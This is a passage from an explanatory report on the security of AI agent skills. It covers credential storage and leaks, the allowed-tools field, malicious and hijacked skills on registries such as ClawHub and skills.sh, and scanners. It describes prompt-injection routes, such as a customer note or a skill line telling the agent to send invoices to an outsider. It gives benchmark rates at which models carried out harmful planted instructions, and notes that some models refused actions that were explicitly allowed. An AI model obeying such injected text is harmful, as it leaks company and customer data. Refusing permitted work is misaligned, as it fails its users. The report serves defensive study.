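| Email account | Could expose all correspondence | Could forward incoming mail elsewhere | Could remove a customer's complaint | Needed |
| Team chat | Could expose private discussions | Could alter earlier messages | Could remove earlier messages | Needed |

In this count, saving a draft is part of sending an email. An agent that checks the Sent folder when a send confirmation is lost would need a fifth permission, to read email. Real services also divide their scopes differently, and some offer only read access or full access.

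The agent does the same routine work with four permissions as with 16, so nobody has a reason to notice the 12 it doesn't need until something goes wrong.

Even with only the four permissions it needs for the overdue-invoices skill, the agent can read what every customer owes, read notes that may quote a customer's own words, and send email to anyone. Security researchers call this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Pandey and colleagues found it in 628 of the 6,309 skills they examined, although they didn't observe any data leaking that way.

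The clerk's laptop probably also holds credentials unrelated to invoices. Suppose it has a key for the company's cloud storage, a login for the website and a saved session for the payroll service. If each allows four operations, the total number of operations rises from 16 to 28, but the skill still needs only four.

Whether the agent can reach those extra credentials depends on where it runs. In Claude Code, a skill normally has the user's full local privileges, although *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that there are now modes that isolate files and network connections. A company that counts only the services named in SKILL.md would miss everything else the skill can reach on the laptop.

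### Where the credential is kept

The token for the accounting service could reach the agent in several ways. They differ in who can copy the token, where the copies end up and what it takes to cancel it:

| Arrangement | Who can read the credential | Where copies can end up | How to cancel it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pasted into the conversation | The model, the AI provider's systems and anyone who can open the chat | Chat history, logs, the agent's memory, code it writes | Revoke it at the service and issue a new one |
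| Written in a skill file | Everyone who has the folder | Old versions, other people's copies, the context window | Revoke it at the service, since deleting the line leaves the copies |
| Environment variable | The harness and usually every program it starts | Debugging output, crash reports | Revoke it at the service, then restart programs that hold the old value |
| Stored by a logged-in program | That program and often other programs under the same user account | Settings files, backups, the program's logs | End the session at the service, since logging out may delete only the local copy |
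| Issued through OAuth | The program that receives the token | That program's storage and logs | Withdraw the program's access in the account settings |
| Held by an MCP server | The server and anyone who can read its configuration | Server logs, error reports, caches | Revoke it at the service and update the server |
| Held by a credential broker | The broker and possibly its administrators | The broker's logs, if it records whole requests | Disable the connection at the broker, and revoke the credential if it may have leaked |

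Pasting a credential into the chat is the easiest way to give it to the agent and the hardest to clean up after. Suppose the agent reports that the accounting service has refused a request, and the clerk pastes the token into the chat to help. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how such a secret spreads into conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages. Most of these systems keep text and make it easy to find by design, so deleting the chat message may leave several copies.

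A token in a skill file goes to everyone who installs the skill. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found credentials written into 107 of the 17,022 skills sampled. Disguising a secret doesn't help much. The paper describes one that a developer had written in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. After developers removed the secrets from the original projects, the same secrets remained in more than 50 independent copies.

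An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program. A program normally passes its variables to any program it starts, so a token set for the harness also reaches list_overdue.py, even though that script only compares dates. Developers often keep these values in a file named .env, which adds a copy on disk. Putting the token in a command is even riskier, because other programs on the computer can often see the command and the harness may log it. Chen and colleagues found 77 skills that exposed credentials in ways like this.

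If the clerk has already logged in to a program, that program can attach the token for the agent. The agent only has to write a command such as "list invoices", and the token never needs to appear in the context window. This makes the token harder to copy, but misusing it is just as easy because the agent can still run any command the login permits.

With OAuth, the clerk signs in at the accounting service, sees which scopes a program is requesting and approves them. The service issues an access token, which usually expires soon, and often a refresh token for getting new ones. The clerk doesn't share a password and can withdraw one program's access without affecting the others, although an access token already issued may keep working until it expires. OAuth only covers how the service issues the token, so a poorly written program can still print it or save it in a readable file.

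Few MCP servers use OAuth, however. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers in which 88% required credentials, 8.5% used OAuth, and 53% relied on personal access tokens or on fixed keys, which usually work until someone cancels them.

An MCP server can hold the token and offer the agent only functions such as reading invoices. If the server runs on another machine, the agent can't open its files. If it runs on the clerk's laptop, the token may be in a configuration file that the agent can read. People also publish these files by mistake. *Agent Authenticator* cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid. Tokens that pass through a server can also end up in the detailed logs, error traces and temporary caches that developers add to see what it is doing, according to *What Happens Locally,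 Leaks Globally* (2026), which examined 10,655 MCP servers.

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the secret and attaches it to approved requests, so the agent never sees it. Kenney and colleagues tested one. A script with no credential made a successful request to GitHub because the broker added the token on the way. The token didn't appear in the script's environment variables, in the files they checked or in requests to other websites. All 16 security checks passed, but the test was small and the researchers' own company makes the broker. A connection to a different service failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request, but nothing leaked.

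A broker does little to reduce the risk from excessive permissions. If the accounting token can delete invoices, an agent that has never seen the token can still ask the broker to delete one. On their own 25-point scale, Kenney and colleagues rated the risk from a pasted secret at 25 without the broker and 4 with it. For a connection with too much authority, the rating fell only from 20 to 15.

### Credentials that leak by accident

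The most detailed evidence on leaks comes from Chen and colleagues, who drew 17,022 skills from the 170,226 listed on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026. They searched the files for signs of credential handling and ran 3,156 candidates in Claude Code with fake credentials, marked so that any leak could be traced to one skill. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times on material with planted text, such as a web page containing an instruction to output the key. Three researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

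They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. They attributed 437 of these to carelessness and judged the other 83 malicious.

By far the most common mistake was printing a secret. Developers often print a program's internal values while testing it, and some forget to remove the line before publishing. An ordinary program's output might go to a screen that only the developer sees, but a harness puts a skill's output in the model's context window, where it becomes part of the conversation. One skill for Google Workspace printed its access token and refresh token. Printing and similar exposure accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills and affected 352 of those skills.

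Of these 437 skills, 200 leaked in at least two of the three runs on ordinary tasks. The other 237 leaked in at most one of those runs, but did so at least once when the material contained planted text.

Li, Guo and colleagues found far fewer printed secrets in ClawHub, another registry. Their automated search of all 48,682 skills flagged 2,511. They checked the 433 with the clearest evidence by hand and confirmed 22 leaks. Most of the others printed something harmless, such as a key's name or a masked key. From a sample of the remaining flagged skills, they estimated about 125 more leaks. The total is about 0.3% of all skills, compared with 2.1% for printing and similar exposure in the study by Chen and colleagues.

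The gap may partly reflect real differences between the registries, but the methods differ too. Running a skill can reveal secrets that exist only while it runs, which a search of its code would miss. Li, Guo and colleagues also used a narrower definition, counting only real secret values that reached the printed output. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but at either rate, a million skills would include thousands that leak secrets.

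Chen and colleagues suspect that AI coding tools spread the habit of writing credentials into files, because 72% of those cases had signs of AI assistance in their project history. They don't report how common such signs are among skills without this fault, so the 72% may only reflect how many skill authors use AI tools.

The list_overdue.py script does not need the accounting token, because it reads an export that another tool has already fetched. Suppose a colleague changes it to fetch the invoices directly and adds a line that prints the whole request, including the token. Every Monday run would then put the token in the conversation. Deleting the line would stop new leaks, but the company would also have to cancel the token, since earlier conversations would still contain it.

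### What allowed-tools allows

Despite its name, the allowed-tools field doesn't take any tools away. Agent Skills describes the listed tools only as "pre-approved to run".

Suppose the allowed-tools field in the frontmatter of overdue-invoices lists only Read, the tool for opening files. In Claude Code, the agent can then open files without asking the clerk. It can still run commands and send email, subject to the usual permission settings. Anthropic states that every tool remains callable and that the advance approval ends when the user sends the next message. Deleting the field would make the skill slightly safer, because the clerk might then be asked before the agent opens a file.

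GitHub treats the field the same way in Copilot, where unlisted tools still require confirmation. It warns users not to approve shell commands in advance unless they have reviewed the skill and its scripts and fully trust the source. Approval for every shell command covers far more than list_overdue.py, including commands that read other credentials or contact other services.

When Claude Code runs without an interactive session, it applies the field even if the skill comes from a project the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic therefore advises users to check the field before running Claude Code in someone else's project. An organisation can also make Claude Code ignore the field in personal and project skills. The Agent Skills guide for harness makers suggests loading a project's skills only after the user has marked the project as trusted, but doesn't require this.

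Some controls do restrict tools. Claude Code has a separate field, disallowed-tools, which removes tools until the user's next message, and users can write deny rules that apply to every skill. GitHub says a deny rule in Copilot's command-line program overrides any approval. These controls block tools or commands but don't limit the credentials themselves. If the email tool is available, blocking the shell won't stop the agent from emailing the wrong customer.

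A request for approval may not reach a person, either. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, Claude Code starts in auto mode. Anthropic says that in this mode a classifier (a model that sorts requests) decides most permission prompts. A company that expects the clerk to approve each email should check which mode the clerk is using.

The allowed-tools field is also a poor guide to what a skill does. Pandey and colleagues found it in only 770 of the 6,061 skills whose frontmatter they could parse. Of those 770, 59% left out some type of access that their files appeared to use, 39% approved a type that their files didn't appear to need, and some did both. The specification allows omissions, since the field was never meant as a complete list. Approving too much is more serious, because it removes permission prompts. The field also has no way to name a credential, so an author can't use it to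 state that overdue-invoices needs only read access to the accounting service.

Li, Wu and colleagues compare skills with ChatGPT plugins, an older and stricter kind of extension that OpenAI introduced in 2023 and closed in 2024. Each plugin listed the operations it offered, and the model could call only those. Skills are more flexible because their authors can describe any procedure in ordinary language, but a company has to work out for itself what access a skill needs.

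### What 6,309 skills can reach

In a study published in October 2026, Pandey and colleagues tried to work this out from the files of skills on two marketplaces, SkillsMP and ClawHub. A language model read every file in each skill and listed the types of access the skill appeared to use. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment that recorded its tool calls, programs and network connections. A second model, from a different company, assessed nearly all of the recordings.

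About half of the skills showed evidence of running shell commands. The shares for other types of access were lower:

| Type of access | Share of skills |
| --- | --- |
| Shell commands | About 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Network connections | 31% |
| Credentials | 13% |

The 13% figure counts only skills whose files show evidence of credential access. The share that could reach a credential is probably much higher, because a shell command can often read the same files and variables as the user. Depending on the installation, a skill that never mentions credentials might be able to reach dozens of them, and a skill written to use a token might find none.

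The sandbox runs showed less activity than the files suggested. The researchers recorded shell commands for 518 skills (about 8% of the total) and credential reads for 344 (about 5%). A single run uses only part of a skill, so these counts miss some behaviour. They may also include actions unrelated to the skill, since shell commands also appeared in every comparison run the researchers did for a smaller group of skills.

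Pandey and colleagues scored each skill's exposure, meaning how much damage its access could do, separately from signs of malice. They judged 338 skills (5.4%) suspicious or malicious and rated the exposure of 1,621 as high or critical. About four in five of those 1,621 skills (1,306) showed no sign of malice. A well-meant version of overdue-invoices could easily be one of them.

Reviewers read 140 skills chosen at random from all those the scanner had judged harmless and found no missed threats, which puts the likely miss rate below about 2.1%. The check is weaker for skills with high exposure, which matter most here. A sample of 140 would include only about 31 of them on average, and finding no threats among 31 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 9%.

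The figures also come from the scanner's makers, and no outside group has tested the scanner. Repeated scans gave the same verdict 84% of the time. The researchers left out the most popular skills and unused ones, and one publisher supplied 266 of the remaining skills. The percentages therefore describe this sample better than they do either marketplace.

The most popular skills were more likely than the least popular to have at least medium exposure or a specific risk finding. The shares were 42.6% and 35.5% on SkillsMP, and 69.6% and 62.4% on ClawHub. This is probably because people install skills that do more, which usually need more access.

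## How faulty and malicious skills cause harm, and how common they are

A skill can do harm because its author meant it to, because somebody else took it over, or because its author made a mistake. Estimates of how many public skills are dangerous range from about one in 600 to one in four. The low figure counts only skills that researchers caught acting maliciously, while the high one also counts skills that were carelessly written.

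### Hostile authors, hijackers and careless authors

A hostile author writes a skill to steal or sabotage. The skill may also do its advertised job, so the user has little reason to suspect it. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill that secretly copied every message to an attacker. If the accounts department installed a free reminder skill like that, the right customers would still get their emails each Monday, but the attacker would learn who owed the company money.

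A hijacker takes over a skill that people already use, for instance by breaking into its author's account. Some registries make this easier by linking to a skill on GitHub instead of keeping their own copy. If the author renames the GitHub account, someone else may be able to claim the old name and put a different skill at the same address. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found seven abandoned repositories that could have been taken over this way. Two registries, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, listed 121 skills from them. Most of these skills had few downloads (on skills.sh, the median was 25 and the maximum 2,032). But the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars, GitHub's version of a "like", so there may be more such repositories. They registered the old account names and kept them so that attackers couldn't claim them.

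*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts careless skill authors as a third type of adversary, although they mean no harm. Carelessness caused most of the credential leaks that Chen and colleagues confirmed. A carelessly written skill can also help an attacker. If list_overdue.py always installed the newest version of someone else's software package, anyone who gained control of that package could run code on the clerk's laptop.

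The difference between faulty and malicious skills matters once a company discovers a problem. A careless author will probably fix a bug that someone reports, but after a deliberate theft the company has to assume that the attacker has its credentials.

### Four routes to harm

Someone could make a skill harmful by adding a single line to reminder-policy.md saying that every reminder must also go to an outside address "for the records". The agent can't easily tell that this is an attack, because some companies do want such copies. Defences against prompt injection (text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it came from its user) often try to separate instructions from data. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill-Inject* that this is little use for a skill, because a skill file consists entirely of instructions.

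Scripts can do damage more directly, and an agent may run one without reading it. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a skill presented as a calculator that contained code giving an attacker control of the user's computer. But of the 632 flaws they catalogued in malicious skills, only 8.5% were in separate code files, while 84.2% were in SKILL.md. SKILL.md can itself contain commands for the agent to run, so these figures don't show that attackers rely mainly on persuasion.

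A skill can also fetch text or code from the internet each time it runs. That content can change after a review, so a reviewer may find nothing wrong with the skill's folder. A skill for Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, had agents return to the site every few hours and replace their instructions if a new version was available. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, warned that the site's operator could use this to take control of all its users' agents, 1.5 million by their count, but didn't report that the operator had done so. They found fetching of this kind in 2.9% of skills on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, and in 21% of the skills they had confirmed as malicious.

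Attackers on ClawHub have mostly used a simpler version, in which the skill claims to need another program that is actually malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found this false requirement in 607 of them (86.3%). However, a few large campaigns produced most of the 703, so the percentage mainly reflects the methods of a few attackers.

The fourth route is hostile text in the data that an outside service returns. In this case, the skill itself may have no fault.

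### A note from a customer

Suppose the company's website has a contact form that saves whatever customers type to the notes in the customer database. One customer writes a note that reads like an internal request to send the current list of unpaid invoices to a certain address. On Monday the agent follows the overdue-invoices skill and reads the notes to find out who disputes a bill. If it mistakes this note for a company request, it may email the list to an outsider.

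The leak requires all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted text and an outgoing channel. Without access to other customers' invoices, the agent would have nothing to reveal. If it never read the notes, it wouldn't see the false request, and if it couldn't send email, it couldn't send the list to anyone outside the company. But the overdue-invoices skill needs the invoices and the email account, and an agent that skips the notes will demand payment from customers who dispute their bills. The company could instead record disputes in a yes-or-no field and have the agent read that field rather than the notes, which leaves a customer no room to write a request.

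The clerk's approval gives some protection. An eighth draft to an unfamiliar address would stand out, but an extra paragraph in an ordinary reminder might not. The clerk might also not notice that a draft is missing. If a false note marks a customer as having paid, the agent may not draft a reminder to that customer, which harms the company even though no data leaves it.

Many skills handle text from strangers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of skills on ClawHub, and nine of the 100 most used on skills.sh, bring in material such as web pages or social media posts. Most have a good reason to do so.

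### How often agents obey

A hostile instruction does no damage if the agent ignores it. Schmotz and colleagues added harmful instructions to 23 skills and gave agents ordinary tasks that used those skills. Some of the instructions were ones that no agent should ever follow, such as deleting all of the user's files. In single runs, the models differed widely in how often they carried these out:

| Model | Plainly harmful instructions carried out |
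| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% |

Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, did best, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a safer one. These rates are for one attempt, but a published skill may run thousands of times, and an attacker needs only one success.

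Other instructions, such as backing up each document to an outside server, could be acceptable in one company and a security breach in another. Without a company rule, agents followed between 41% (Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of these instructions. For three of the models, a system prompt rule forbidding the action lowered the average rate at which they went ahead from 46.8% to 26.1%. Agents also obeyed more often when the harmful part was in a script (71.8%) than when it was in the text of SKILL.md (53.8%), in many cases because they hadn't looked at the script before running it.

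Caution can also stop an agent from doing what it should. When the system prompt explicitly allowed the action, some models became less likely to carry it out. Such an agent might refuse to send copies of reminders to the company's own auditor.

These models are now about a year old. In October 2026, *SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, most of them newer, on 60 tasks in which something was wrong with a skill's version, permissions or workflow. For example, an old version with a known flaw might still run after someone had selected the repaired one. In 103 of 840 runs (12.3%), the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's goal. The user would have received a correct result and had no obvious reason to look further.

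Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task and carried out the attack in 17 of its 60 runs. Its successor, Sonnet 5, did so in only two, as did GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna never did, but it completed only 19 of the tasks. The total of 103 such runs excludes those in which the attack succeeded but the user's task failed, so the attacks worked in more than 12.3% of runs.

A model that does better on one benchmark may still be vulnerable to other attacks. *One Skill, Two Masters* (Hao, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that skills altered by an attacker caused the intended harm within two attempts in 69% to 86% of cases with Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company therefore can't assume that a newer model will protect it from a bad skill.

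All of these tests start with a skill or situation that somebody has tampered with. A user's risk also depends on how many such skills are in circulation.

### Flaws in a quarter of skills

In December 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP. They removed duplicates, dead links, very short files and non-English files, which left 31,132. One scanner searched the files for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately. Another looked for signs such as invisible text and embedded passwords. Together they picked out 12,847 candidates. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then read each candidate in full and judged whether it had a real flaw. The final count of flawed skills was 8,126, or 26.1% of the 31,132.

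To measure the error rates, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and found flaws in 63. The automated method flagged 60 skills, 52 of them correctly, and missed 11. Its precision (the share of flagged skills that really had a flaw) was therefore 52/60, or 86.7%, and its recall (the share of flawed skills that it found) was 52/63, or 82.5%. False alarms and misses nearly cancel out. If the same rates held for the whole collection, the true share would be

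26.1% × 86.7% / 82.5% ≈ 27.4%

Liu, Wang and colleagues give a range of 23% to 30%, partly because repeating a scan with the language model didn't always produce the same result.

The definition of a flaw matters more than these errors. It covered everything from stealing passwords to installing a software package without specifying an exact version. Leaving the version unspecified is a common shortcut among programmers, and it was the most frequent problem in a sample of 1,218 skills that the researchers sorted by type. The method also flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, which are supposed to do things that look dangerous. Excluding these skills would lower the overall figure to 24.8%.

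A smaller group, 5.2% of all the skills, contained patterns that the researchers took as strong signs of malice, such as disguised code. They didn't run the skills, so they couldn't check what this code would do.

### 157 malicious skills among 98,380

A second study with the same lead author, Yi Liu, did run them. In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries and used a similar scan to pick 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded its network traffic and the files it touched. Of the candidates, 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers examined all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, about 0.16% of the skills collected. The registries later removed all 157.

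Liu, Chen and colleagues classed 110 of the 157 skills as data thieves, which typically ran code from outside and collected credentials. Another 16 tried to override the agent's instructions, and eight did both. A single attacker who imitated well-known brands was responsible for about 85 of the skills (54.1%), so there were far fewer independent attackers than skills.

The true share is probably higher than 0.16%. Each test stopped after 60 seconds, so it would have missed any attack that waits longer. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed and judged that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, there would be about 80 more attacks among all 4,130, raising the share to about 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the 413 contained code that hadn't activated within the minute, and some of that code could be harmful too. The researchers also never ran the 94,093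 skills that passed the first scan.

Even so, 5.2% of skills looked malicious in the earlier study, while a month later, on the same two registries, researchers could confirm malice in a share about one-thirtieth as large.

### Why the rates differ

Other counts vary just as much, because researchers chose different registries and required different amounts of proof. In early February 2026, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk examined all the skills they could find on ClawHub and the 100 most used on skills.sh, 3,984 in total. They found at least one critical flaw in 534 (13.4%) and confirmed by hand that 76 (1.9%) were malicious. The malicious share is about 12 times what Liu, Chen and colleagues found, but ClawHub was facing a wave of attacks at the time. The 76 also include copies of the same skill under different names, and one publisher had uploaded more than 40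 skills that followed a single pattern.

Snyk's publicity blurred the difference between vulnerable and malicious skills. The headline of Snyk (2026) refers to "1467 Malicious Payloads", but the technical report gives 1,467 as the number of skills with security issues, most of which involve no malice. According to the announcement, a skill installed in the past month also has a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, which would be true only if people picked skills at random. Installations are concentrated in the most popular skills, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical flaw in any of the top 100 on skills.sh.

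Counts of embedded secrets also need careful reading. The Snyk researchers found passwords or keys written into 34 skills on ClawHub and into 32% of the confirmed malicious ones. Some were honest authors' own keys, left in by accident. Others were part of the attack, such as the password for a server that collects stolen data. Holzbauer and colleagues counted only credentials that still worked when tested, and found 12 in 238,180 skills.

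In that collection of 238,180 skills from three registries and GitHub, existing tools had flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills as suspicious, depending on the scanner and the registry. Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many alarms were false because the tools looked at each skill in isolation. A skill that handles login keys, for example, looks alarming alone but makes sense in a project for managing servers. The researchers sampled skills that two scanners had both flagged and had a language model compare each one with the rest of its repository. Of the 2,887 they could check, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Because the sample included only flagged skills, this percentage is weak evidence of the share of all skills that are malicious.

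The method could also miss malicious skills, because an attacker can put one in a convincing project. Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and considered all 18 harmless, but that result is still compatible with up to about 15% of the flagged repositories being harmful. The comparison left out ClawHub, where the best-known attacks took place, because skills there have no GitHub repository to compare.

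Scans of two larger collections found rates closer to the figure from Liu, Chen and colleagues. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries and flagged 620, of which reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious. The antivirus company ESET examined 900,000 skills and had blocked more than 3,000 as malicious by the middle of 2026, according to Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*. Six months earlier it had blocked about 600. The total number of skills was also growing very quickly, so this rise doesn't show that the average skill had become more dangerous.

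| Source | Skills examined | What counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from two registries | Any of 14 kinds of flaw | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, nearly all from ClawHub | A critical flaw | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 | Malice confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 that two scanners had already flagged | Still suspicious beside its repository | 0.52% |
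| ESET, in Palmer | 900,000 from public repositories | Blocked as malicious | About 0.3% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 from seven registries | Malice confirmed by hand | 0.27% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from two registries | Malice confirmed in a sandbox and by hand | 0.16% |

A few malicious skills per thousand is a reasonable estimate for broad collections. At that rate, a registry of 1.5 million skills would contain several thousand malicious ones. Pandey and colleagues reported a much higher figure, 5.4%, but it includes skills that were only suspicious.

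Some published counts can't be turned into a rate. JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software, reported 969 skills with seriously harmful content in its annual report on software supply chains. Underhill (2026) covered the report in late May in *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026*. JFrog analysed 18.2 billion software files and packages of every kind, but that total doesn't show how many were skills.

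### From ClawHub to skills.sh

The first large wave of attacks hit ClawHub in January 2026, when OpenClaw had just become popular. The Hacker News (2026) reported that ClawHub placed only a minimal restriction on who could publish skills. Security researchers at OpenSourceMalware counted 28 malicious skills from 27 to 29 January and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February. Most were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools. They tricked users into running commands that installed malware, which stole wallet keys, login keys for other computers and passwords saved in the browser. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported more than 230 malicious skills up to 1 February.

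Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 (11.9%) malicious. According to SC Media, 335 of these seemed to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* explains that the attackers signed up as ordinary developers and uploaded skills to ClawHub in bulk.

Estimates of the percentage of skills that are malicious went out of date within weeks. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, says Bitdefender reported that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed were malicious. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a March figure from Cisco, which put the campaign at over 800 skills, roughly 20% of the registry. This implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, which was ClawHub's size in early February. By 9 March, Holzbauer and colleagues had counted 18,412 skills there, and 800 would have been about 4% of them.

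Koi, Antiy, Bitdefender, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco all sell security products, so they benefit when the threat looks large. But they were right about the basic facts, since several groups found the same campaign independently.

ClawHub responded by letting users report skills and adding automatic scans, but the attacks continued on a smaller scale. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked, and OpenClaw deleted them after receiving the report. In June, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, described a skill named "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked developers and agents into running harmful installation steps.

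In August, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* exposed more patient attackers. They published skills on skills.sh under names resembling those of real skills for Paperclip and Browser Use, two popular AI tools. The skills were harmless copies at first, but on 11 July, after the Paperclip copies had been installed many times, the attackers added malicious code. The new version had agents collect login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and send them to the attackers, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

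By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installations for the Paperclip group. Zenity Labs, which also sells security products, couldn't say how many people the attack harmed. The installation count isn't enough to work this out, because one person can install a skill many times and the count includes installations from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean. Still, the count shows that popularity is a weak sign of safety. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had already warned in February that attackers can inflate download counts.

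The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reported that Zenity presented the research at Black Hat, a security conference. Vercel, which owns skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills Zenity had identified. Copies already on users' computers stayed there until someone deleted them by hand. A company with one of those copies would also have to cancel every credential the agent could reach.

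## How skills are checked before installation and after updates

Before installing a skill, a company can read its files, scan them, run the skill in isolation and look into who published it. It can then pin the skill to the version it checked and review each update. These checks catch many bad skills, but most examine only the skill's folder, and what a skill does also depends on things outside that folder. Scanners also raise so many false alarms that a person still has to make the final decision.

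### Reading every file

Anthropic advises users to review everything in a skill's folder, including images, and to look for network connections or file access that don't fit the skill's purpose. This is realistic for a single skill, since the median folder is only a few pages long.

*OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained*, a guide to a list of skill risks by the security company Adversa AI, gives more detailed advice. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes such lists for many kinds of software.) The guide recommends reading the frontmatter and any list of prerequisites, opening every link, treating any instruction to paste a command as hostile until proven otherwise, and noting any files that are hard to inspect, such as archives and compiled code.

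For overdue-invoices, the best person to read reminder-policy.md is someone in the accounts department, who would know at once that the company doesn't copy its reminders to an outside address. The same person might miss a bad line in list_overdue.py, so a programmer should read the script.

### Searching for dangerous patterns

A static scanner searches a skill's files for known warning signs without running them, and usually finishes in under a second. This works reasonably well for code but less well for written instructions. Snyk points out that a leaked key has a specific format, whereas people can phrase a harmful instruction in endless ways. A scanner may recognise a command that uploads a file but miss an English sentence asking the agent to upload it.

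A scanner can also skip part of a skill. The security consultancy Trail of Bits got test skills past every scanner it tried, and Adversa AI reports that some of those scanners skipped some of the content. A scanner should list the files it examined so that users can tell whether the scan was complete.

### Comparing a skill with its stated purpose

Sending email is normal for the overdue-invoices skill but alarming in a skill that resizes photos. A language model can judge whether a skill's behavior fits its purpose, which a list of patterns can't do.

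SkillProbe (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks skills in three phases. First, it looks for malicious code, risky software packages and unreasonable permissions, and blocks the skill if any one of these checks turns up a serious problem. Next, models list what the documentation declares and what the code can do, in pairs such as "invoices, read". If the documentation mentions only reading invoices but the code can also read saved passwords, the skill has an undeclared function. The last phase looks for dangerous combinations of skills by labelling each skill's risky outputs and sensitive inputs and matching them against nine rules. For example, one rule would cover a pair in which one skill passes on a customer's note and the other runs any text it receives as a command.

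Guo and colleagues ran SkillProbe on the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub in March 2026. It approved 9.9% with no findings and 59.8% with minor ones, and marked the other 30.4% "conditional", meaning a person should look at them. The researchers conclude that over 90% failed a rigorous audit, but that figure includes the 59.8% approved with minor findings. They didn't test SkillProbe on skills already known to be malicious or harmless, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown.

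The verdict depends heavily on the model. Among the 20 most downloaded skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 45% as conditional, while GPT-5.2-Codex marked 5%. The results on combinations of skills are also hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues found 75,373 links among 499 skills, but a link only means that two skills share a type of risk, and many linked skills may never exchange data.

SkillLite, built by Ou and colleagues, has measured error rates. It uses a small model that a company can run on its own computer, so private files don't have to go to an outside provider. Ordinary code first collects suspicious operations from every file, along with the surrounding text. The model then reads SKILL.md and infers a list of abilities the skill should need. Finally, it uses that list and the collected evidence to judge whether the skill is malicious.

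Ou and colleagues used three test sets. MalSkillBench has 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, and SkillTrustBench has 2,863 and 1,643. The third set has the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed in public registries, plus 299 harmless ones. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of malicious skills caught and the second is the share of harmless skills wrongly flagged:

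| Scanner | MalSkillBench | SkillTrustBench | Confirmed registry attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillLite | 86.9% / 5.1% | 96.1% / 5.0% | 73.7% / 4.8% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 91.1% / 23.0% | 90.2% / 23.7% | 87.3% / 16.7% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a model | 90.7% / 46.0% | 95.0% / 43.6% | 81.5% / 26.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, patterns only | 25.7% / 12.0% | 71.3% / 13.8% | 7.2% / 4.4% |
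| SkillWard | 60.7% / 0.8% | 82.1% / 0.5% | 7.1% / 0.3% |

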